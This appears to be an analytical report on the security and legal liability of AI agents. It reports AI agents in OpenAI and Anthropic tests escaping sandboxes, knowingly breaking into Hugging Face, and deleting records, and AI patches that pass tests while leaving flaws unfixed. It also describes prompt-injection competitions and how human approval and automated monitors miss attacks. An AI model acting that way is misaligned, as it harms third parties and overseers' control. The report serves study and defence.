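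AI might eventually write the patches too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-management company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. The researchers chose difficult flaws, and both developers have since released stronger models, but a maintainer who accepts a patch from an AI model still has to check it.

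From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others before disclosing them, down from its usual 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, an attacker's model probably can too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger support this, having risen from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

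Anthropic offers to include a patch where it can, to agree on a pace with each project before sending many reports, and to allow more time for flaws in systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It has also been slow to enforce its existing deadline and is giving maintainers of overdue projects another 30 days. The policy still puts most of the pressure on maintainers. They did not ask for the AI search and may earn nothing from the software, but users will turn to them first if an attacker exploits a flaw after the deadline.

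### Whether the gap is widening

IBM first asked about AI security in 2025, so its study allows one comparison over time. The earlier figures come from IBM (2025) and IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). The earlier figures for "shadow AI", or AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, come from ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more*.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
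|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Had an AI-related breach | 13% | about 20% |
| Lacked proper AI access controls, among those with an AI-related breach | 97% | 92% |
| Had no AI governance policy in place | 63% | 68% |
| Shadow AI played a part | 20% of organisations | 43% of security incidents |

Access controls improved by five points, while policies became rarer by the same amount. Chance could explain either change, particularly the one in access controls, which compares about 80 organisations with about 120 different ones. Controls therefore seem to have stayed about the same while more people used AI more often. If so, the gap did grow, because more AI was running under the same weak controls.

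The rise in AI-related breaches is unlikely to be due to chance, but breaches could increase even if controls were improving, because attackers have more to attack as companies use more AI. Shadow AI is more direct evidence about controls, since it is by definition outside the employer's control. TechCentral.ie reports that its share of incidents more than doubled. Some of that increase may have come from companies learning to look for it, and the published figures for the two years do not measure quite the same thing. More than half of the breached organisations now plan to buy AI security and governance tools, many more than in 2025, so the next study may show some improvement.

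By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to software maintainers and knew of patches for 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message by Coopersmith (2026) to a security mailing list. By 2 November, the patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Repair is speeding up, but AI is adding reports faster than people can resolve them. Some of the newer reports are unchecked and will turn out to be false alarms, and many maintainers have had only a few weeks to respond.

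That gap is widening, but it differs from Anscombe's because it concerns old flaws in ordinary software and would exist even if no company had ever deployed an agent. The closest figures for agents are the 40 per cent of organisations with access controls on AI and the "fewer than half" that secure non-human identities. IBM's article gives no earlier value for either, so they show a large gap in 2026 but not whether it was smaller the year before.

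## Experiments on agent controls and human approval

Anscombe recommends switching off an AI system that is not under control and restarting it with the right controls. This assumes that such controls exist and that people can apply them. Surveys are little help in checking that assumption, because a company can truthfully report having a control that does not work. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on two of the main controls: technical defences against prompt injection, and human approval.

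### Why limiting permissions is not enough

When the architecture practice's agent sent out the salary list, the email service accepted the request because it came with the office manager's permissions. The attacker only had to get the agent to follow the planted text and did not need to steal a password.

This is possible because the agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's task and whatever the agent has read into one long text, which it passes to the model at every step (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The client's email therefore sits in the same text as the office manager's request. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but this only makes a model less likely to obey the email.

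Least privilege would have protected the salary list. But an agent that answers clients has to read emails from strangers and send replies, and those two permissions are enough for it to leak one client's plans to another.

### A public competition to attack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models in invented situations, such as an agent sorting a user's email. Each participant controlled one piece of material that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. Users tend to see only that answer, so they would probably not notice such an attack.

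The participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts, and at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email, at 4.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents that operated a screen and 2.5 per cent for coding agents.

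A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection because an attacker can keep trying. Participants found at least one attack that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the agent's conversation with its user, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw how the model responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks, and say the rates do not measure how often attacks happen. Several developers of the tested models sponsored the competition, though participants did not know which model they were attacking.

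*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with a similar overall result, in which more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded. By the paper's own measure, which gives higher figures than a simple share of attempts, the success rate was 27.1 per cent for attacks through planted material and 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent.

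Newer models do better in at least one test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on coding agents. None worked on three recent Claude models when an automated check reviewed their actions, and 0.09 per cent worked on Anthropic's latest models without it. The attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8 per cent of the time with a comparable check and 19 per cent without. Anthropic paid for the test, and the attacks had been prepared in advance against an older Claude model. Attackers who can adapt to the model they are targeting would probably do better.

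### Keeping untrusted text away from the decisions

Some defences split the work between two models so that neither has to recognise an attack. One decides what to do without seeing any text an outsider might have written, and the other reads that text but cannot act.

In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The software first covers the review and any advertisements with labelled placeholders. The deciding model sees the rest of the page and writes a short program for the next action, which is to fetch the review and type it into the description field. The reading model opens the review only after the program is written. If the review contains an instruction to change a different field,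 the program is already fixed, so the agent copies the instruction into the description with the rest of the review.

The researchers tested agents on 400 tasks across four simulated websites, with three models and five runs of each task. The agents completed an average of 53.6 per cent of the tasks with the defence and 55.1 per cent without it. The effect varied by model and website, from a fall of 13.4 percentage points in one combination to a gain of 20.4 in another. Tasks took about three times as long with the defence.

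These runs contained no attacks. The security claim rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the software correctly labels everything an attacker could have written. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand. If a rule wrongly marked an advertisement as trusted, an attacker could use the advertisement to get past the system's protections, and whoever wrote the rule could also be blamed.

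Earlier defences left many more tasks unfinished. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks important actions that untrusted text may have influenced. In a standard test, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and FIDES stopped them all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL-CUA, which writes a plan for the whole task before looking at the screen.

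| Defence | Kind of task | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Office email and calendar | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES | Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| FIDES | Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES | Workplace messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL-CUA | Simulated websites | 55.1% | 13.2% |
| Secure-CUA | Simulated websites | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The CaMeL-CUA figure comes from its competitors' tests. In Foerster and colleagues' own tests, which used different tasks, the system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. FIDES ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the Secure-CUA tests, so the table probably exaggerates how much of the improvement came from better design.

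The losses are largest when the right action depends on what the untrusted text contains. A client's email may ask for drawings, a meeting or an invoice, and the agent has to know which before it can act. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) address this in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* by letting the model that reads the text reply only in restricted forms, such as yes or no, a number, or a choice from a fixed list. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. A few tasks still needed free text, and for those the agent could ask the user to approve the passage.

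Companies can also choose how strict to be. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of rules enforced by the same software. Agents completed 62.5 per cent of tasks under the looser rules and 33.2 per cent under the stricter ones, compared with 83.7 per cent with only a built-in defence. A manager who picks the looser rules to get more work done could later be asked to explain that choice.

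These defences also leave fewer decisions to people. In simulations reported in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a basic defence of this kind cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, and an agent that planned its work around the rules cut it by a factor of up to 1.9. For example, if a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each task.

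### How often people approve without checking

Until August, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic. Since most commands are harmless, a careful reviewer might also approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they were willing to object. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed approval or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

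Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their approval did not necessarily mean they trusted the agent more.

People can still supervise an agent after switching off approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often approved actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more. Someone who watches the work and steps in may notice more than someone who clicks "approve" every minute.

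Weak review does contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. Like other incident collections, it cannot show how often review fails.

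### Whether reviewers catch errors

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use its coding agent in a study whose purpose they did not know. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

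Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Adding a human reviewer after the check would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and the company benefits when customers let agents work for longer without stopping. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the commands, so the results would have to be heavily biased for human approval to be a strong control.

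People also miss errors when they have time to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write short programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they found the defect.

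A visible failure made participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with a failed test, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has taken over their agent. The 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed. Warnings helped most when they interrupted the work and were easy to check.

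*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for human approval. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60 per cent of the overreaching actions, slightly more than an automated reviewer did. People who set rules in advance blocked only about 40 per cent. Most of their rules required the agent to ask, so they still had to make the decisions themselves, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

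Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had few requests to consider and each request described the action in plain language. The two studies differed in too many ways to prove this, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured as the number of requests grew.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Laboratory studies contain far more errors than ordinary work does because researchers need enough errors to measure. In Yan's study, more than a third of the agent's actions were out of bounds. At work, a reviewer may go for days without seeing a harmful request and so expect the next request to be harmless. Real reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of harmful requests than participants in these studies.

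Other differences, however, could make people better at catching problems at work than in the experiments. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete a month of work. An experienced employee also knows what normal activity looks like. In Dissanayake's study, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent.

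Evidence from real work agrees with the experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers struggled to review code written by agents and treated passing tests as proof that it was correct, much as people did in the laboratory. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with human approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so those who kept human approval may have been doing riskier work.

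A company should therefore expect a busy reviewer to miss many harmful requests, but it cannot take the exact rate from these studies. Most of them concern programmers, so they provide little evidence of how well an accounts clerk would check an agent's payments, which may be easier to understand than code.

### What approval adds up to over a year

Suppose the architecture practice's agent makes 200 requests a day, one in 500 is harmful, and the office manager, who reviews them, catches half of the harmful ones.

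She then sees 1,000 requests in a five-day week, of which two are harmful on average. She stops one and approves the other. Over a working year of 50 weeks, she approves about 50 harmful actions. If she caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, she would approve about 86. An automated check that caught 89 per cent would let 11 through.

Even at the better rate, she approves 999 of every 1,000 requests if she never refuses a harmless one. Someone who clicked "approve" without reading would approve all 1,000, so the practice could not tell them apart by approval rate. She sees no harmful requests on about two days in three.

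At 30 seconds each, the requests take her 100 minutes a day. If the practice sent her only the ten hardest to undo, she could spend ten minutes on each in the same time.

### The moral crumple zone

When one of the 50 harmful actions is discovered, the log will correctly show that the office manager approved it, but this will make it look as if she had more control than she did.

Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anybody planned it. Elish developed the idea from accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral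 Crumple Zones’*, she found that people kept focusing on human responsibility in aviation even as autopilots took over more of the flying.

This is a serious problem for Anscombe's demand that humans be held accountable. A company could meet the demand on paper by adding an "approve" button and recording who pressed it. Anscombe's phrase "humans setting the tasks and guardrails" also covers people with very different amounts of control. The office manager set the task, but the managing partner and the software's supplier decided most of the guardrails. OpenAI has not made clear whether its on-call staff had the authority to stop the test. If they did not, they could be in a similar position over the alert of 27 June.

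Even if Elish is right, the people who design an approval process can be responsible for its results, including when they never see a particular request. They decided how many requests the office manager would receive, what information each one would contain and how much time she would have. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a bare command on a single line. Holding designers responsible also answers part of Matthias's objection that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or control. Nobody may have foreseen that the agent would send a certain file on a certain day, but since Anthropic published its results in August, a designer can easily foresee that someone who reviews 200 such requests a day will approve some harmful ones.

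Two organisations often share the role of designer. The supplier writes the request and is the only one that can make it explain what a command will do. The deployer decides who reviews the request and what other work that person has, so only the practice can give the office manager fewer requests or more time.

Reviewers still have some responsibility. It is fair to blame someone who approved a request they understood, had time to consider and were free to refuse. Users who switch approval off are harder to judge. Some do so knowing the risk, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the choice to fatigue, because users who leave approval on have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

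Automated checks take the human reviewer, the person most likely to be blamed unfairly, out of most decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People would then approve only the actions that could do the most damage, which is fair to them only if they get the time and information to judge each one.

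## Existing law on harm done by an AI agent

The US has no federal statute on who is legally responsible when an AI agent breaks into a computer. Prosecutors and victims have to rely on older laws written with human offenders in mind. Hacking laws mostly depend on intent, so OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is hard to prosecute under them. It is easier to challenge as negligence, which depends on what a careful person or company would have done.

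### What the CFAA requires

The text of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences could apply to a break-in by an AI agent.

| Offence | What the defendant does | Result | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond it | Obtains information | One year, or five in some cases, such as hacking for profit |
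| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmits a program or command | Intentionally causes damage | Ten years, or longer if someone is seriously hurt |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Recklessly causes damage | Five years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Causes damage and loss, even by accident | One year |

The ten-year and five-year terms for damage apply only if the offence causes at least $5,000 in losses or another listed harm, such as a threat to public health.

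The act punishes "whoever" does these things, which includes companies but not software. A court therefore has to find the intention in a person, and a company's intention normally comes from the people who work for it. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to do it. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, compares this to the law on dogs. An owner who orders a dog to attack is guilty because the owner had the intention that the dog could not form, but OpenAI gave no such order.

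Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think (a)(5)(B) offers a way around this problem. They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software and leaves it a route to the internet. That fairly describes OpenAI's test. But in (a)(5)(B), "recklessly" applies to causing damage, and the access must still be intentional. Being reckless about whether its agents would get into someone else's computer does not make a company's access intentional.

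The recklessness argument therefore adds less than it seems to. If prosecutors could prove intentional access, they could already use (a)(2), which requires no damage, or (a)(5)(C), which requires no recklessness. Proving recklessness as well would mainly allow a longer sentence. Without proof of intentional access, (a)(5)(B) would fail too. The defendant in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2007) appealed a conviction that combined intentional access with reckless damage.

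Damage could also be difficult to prove. The act defines it as harm to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems, but OpenAI's agents mostly read and copied data. Prosecutors could argue that planting programs on Hugging Face's machines harmed their integrity. The damage is clearer in Anthropic's case, where Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records, but the evidence of intention is even weaker because Anthropic believed the test had no internet connection.

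### The Morris worm

Schneier asked how the Hugging Face break-in differed from the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm in November 1988 to show how poor network security was. The program copied itself from one computer to the next by exploiting flaws in email and other programs, and by guessing passwords. Morris designed it to check whether each computer already held a copy, but to copy itself anyway every seventh time the answer was yes, in case administrators faked the answer. This made it spread much faster than he expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed.

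A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit rejected this argument and held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Congress has since rewritten that part of the act, but (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) still require intentional access.

The case helps a prosecutor in one respect. Morris was found guilty even though he did not choose the individual computers or direct the worm after releasing it. What a program does can therefore still count as its developer's act, even if the program worked without supervision.

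But Schneier's comparison fails on the most important point, which is intent. Morris built the worm to enter computers where he had no account, and deliberately released it from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. He misjudged how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI misjudged whether its agents could get out at all. The court's reasoning makes OpenAI's kind of mistake a defence, because it relied on a Senate report saying that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

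### The Porsche update

*Bowen v. Porsche* is closer to an AI case because the defendant was a company and the alleged damage was an accident. The owner of a 2011 Porsche claimed that a software update sent by radio in May 2020 made the car's communications unit restart endlessly and drain the battery. Porsche asked a federal court in Georgia to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the owner had not alleged that Porsche itself meant to send anything. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), the court let the CFAA claim proceed because the owner only had to allege that the access was more than "a careless or inadvertent mistake".

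Cohen and colleagues cite the case as one in which a manufacturer accessed a car's system and caused unintended damage. But the court had only assumed that the owner's allegations were true, as it had to at that stage, and Porsche said it could not update those units remotely. The parties settled before the court decided whether the allegations were true, and Porsche agreed to fund repairs of up to $7,500 per car. Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2023) also describes a similar claim against another carmaker, which a federal court in California dismissed in 2022.

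Even if *Bowen* is good law, it helps OpenAI's critics only a little. Someone who sends an update to a car means to reach that car, but nobody at OpenAI meant to reach Hugging Face. The court's test also excludes careless mistakes, and Anthropic's open connection, which resulted from a misunderstanding with its supplier, looks like one.

### Whether warnings can supply the intention

OpenAI's decision to restart its test on 7 July is harder to call inadvertent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), published before OpenAI's technical report, says that criminal intent is difficult to prove when an agent does something nobody could have anticipated, but that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change the analysis. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and received several warnings.

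Alston & Bird also mentions wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they knew it. The doctrine fits OpenAI poorly because its staff investigated the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July, though they seem to have misjudged what they found.

The knowledge was also scattered among the teams that handled the warnings of May, June and July. US courts disagree about whether to combine what separate employees know. Even if a court did so here, the employees together would have known only of a serious risk, and none of them would have intended a break-in.

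Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report published by eNCA, he says a company would have to be "at least reckless", meaning "substantially certain the crime would occur". Criminal lawyers usually apply a less strict test, under which recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. But the law requires the access to be intentional, so something close to Calo's test is probably right. On 7 July OpenAI believed it had repaired the flaw, so its staff were probably not certain that the agents would get out again.

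### Whose access it was

On 4 August, a federal appeals court decided a case about who "accesses" a website when an AI agent visits it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and tried to block it, but Perplexity kept letting customers use it there. In March, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. At the appeal hearing in June, a judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia.

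The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted the order without having to answer him. It held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer was the one accessing Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the technical arrangement decided the case. The assistant sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, but only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The court did not decide whether a company might be the one accessing a site if it had more control over the agent or if its own servers contacted the site.

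OpenAI cannot rely on this reasoning, because its agents ran on its own systems and no customer had given them the task. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* concludes that the decision should not reassure OpenAI or Anthropic. The ruling makes it easier to establish whose access it was, but a claimant would still have to prove that someone intended it.

The decision moves some of the risk onto ordinary users. If the office manager at the architecture practice sent her agent to a supplier's website that bans agents, she would be the person accessing it. The judges thought Congress probably did not want to make criminals of people like her. But they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so a website could sue users for breaking them. In a comment published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric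 Goldman warns that people could accidentally expose themselves to serious legal risk if websites put up more barriers of this kind.

The judges confined their ruling to the facts before them and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in negligence or under other civil law. They were also ruling on a temporary order, without a full trial. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

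### Executive Order 14409 and the civil claim

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing of powerful models, also deals with the CFAA. Section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", and specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully.

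Cohen and colleagues write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot change what counts as a crime under an act of Congress. The word "illegally" also raises the question of intention again. Section 4 is headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", which fits a laboratory that loses control of a test less well than a gang that uses AI to steal data. The order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so Hugging Face could not use it to demand a prosecution.

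Their practical advice is more useful. They tell companies to write down, before a risky test, what could go wrong, which safeguards they are relying on and who approved the test. The record could show that a company took the risk seriously. It would also name the person who made the decision, which OpenAI's published account of the July restart does not.

Victims can sue under section 1030(g) without waiting for a prosecutor. They must usually show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and those losses can include the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring their systems. Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify. It has two years to sue from the break-in or from discovering the damage, so it could file until July 2028. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, but he wants lawmakers to address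 this kind of risk.

A civil court requires less certainty than a criminal court, but a claimant still has to prove that the defendant violated the act, so intent remains a problem. The U.S. Code also bars claims under this section for "negligent design or manufacture" of software. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a complaint about how it trained its models or built its sandbox.

The CFAA works much better against someone who plants instructions for an agent, such as the attacker who wanted the architecture practice's salary list, because that person intends the access.

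### Negligence

Negligence is the main route to compensation for unintended harm. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm.

Duty could be a serious obstacle for a company in Hugging Face's position. US courts readily recognise a duty to avoid injuring people or breaking their property, but many states restrict claims for purely financial loss. Much of Hugging Face's loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. In *Bowen*, the court dismissed the negligence claim but let the owner's claim for trespass to personal property proceed. But trespass generally requires an intentional act, so it would not be an easy alternative against OpenAI.

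OpenAI looks weakest on breach. A court would compare its conduct with that of a reasonably careful laboratory running hacking tests. OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert and restarted it in July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI could reply that no settled standard existed. Calo tells Axios that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove.

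Security norms for AI agents are developing quickly. Since July, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced stricter isolation and closer monitoring. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent. But in a future case, the new measures could help show what a careful company should have done.

A claimant must also show that harm of this kind was foreseeable. In early August, Calo told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of earlier cases, but that the next company would find this much harder. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks later, weakens that argument even for OpenAI. The company already had an example from its own agents, which had reached the internet and created material on Hugging Face's site in May.

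Causation is fairly simple in this case. Without the restart, the agents would not have broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI could point to Hugging Face's own security flaws, but in most states that would reduce the compensation rather than end the claim.

Courts can divide blame among several defendants in the same way, which would matter in the incidents involving Irregular, the outside company that supplied Anthropic's test environments. Meta has also said that a mistake by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a test, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A court could blame Irregular for the connection and the developer for not checking it. The same article lists other people who might sue after a break-in, including customers whose data the agents exposed and shareholders who lost money.

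A claim against the architecture practice would be more ordinary. Employees whose salaries leaked could argue that a careful employer would have given the agent its own account with only the access it needed, an old and cheap precaution known as least privilege. A claim against the model's developer would be harder. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants misled every model at least once, so the developer could say that no competitor had solved the problem. The employees could answer that a developer who knows about a weakness should warn customers or restrict the product. In either claim, they would also have to show more than embarrassment, because US courts often refuse compensation when a leak has caused no measurable loss.

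Claimants may not need to understand how a model works. If an autonomous car runs a red light, for example, a court could infer fault without examining the software, according to Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University. The inference is weaker when an agent escapes from a sandbox through a flaw nobody had discovered, but much stronger when agents escape again a few hours after the company restarts the test.

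### Strict liability and who should pay first

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to some defective products. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Calo thinks courts are unlikely to extend it to AI developers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. His prediction is plausible because judges have traditionally considered an activity's value to the community when deciding whether it is unusually dangerous. Calo still expects negligence law to push developers towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

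Lior argues that the leading AI laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, because they train the models and can test them in ways that a customer cannot. Lior would also assign some liability to companies that host or deploy a model if their choices contributed to the harm.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), an essay that Willison (2026) credits to both Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues instead that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". It holds that a company that would be bound by a contract its employee signed should also be bound by one its AI signed. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI to avoid paying for mistakes. The essay's main example is a German ruling that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google both built and deployed that system, so the ruling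 does not help decide whether the builder or the deployer should be liable when they are different companies.

Schneier's proposal resembles the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employers chose and supervised those staff carefully. But that rule applies only when an employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which the company would be liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now".

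The essay also cites a 2024 Canadian decision in which a small-claims tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Because the case was about negligence and the harm came from a statement to a customer, it gives little guidance on an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer.

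Making the deployer pay is fairest when the deployer made the important choices. The architecture practice decided what its agent could open and could have protected the payroll at little cost, but it had no control over how easily the model followed planted text. If the practice had to pay for every such failure, it would need to recover money from its suppliers, and their contracts might cap the amount. Lior's approach would better suit the part of the loss caused by the model following planted text.

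Both approaches are difficult to apply when a business builds its own agent on an open-weight model. The developer may not know who is using the model, and the business may have removed the model's safeguards.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Alston & Bird sees the law as part of a wider reluctance among legislators to let companies avoid responsibility by arguing that their technology acted on its own.

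AB 316 puts Anscombe's objection to talk of what AI "did" into law, but it gives nobody a new right to sue. A claimant in a negligence case still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame.

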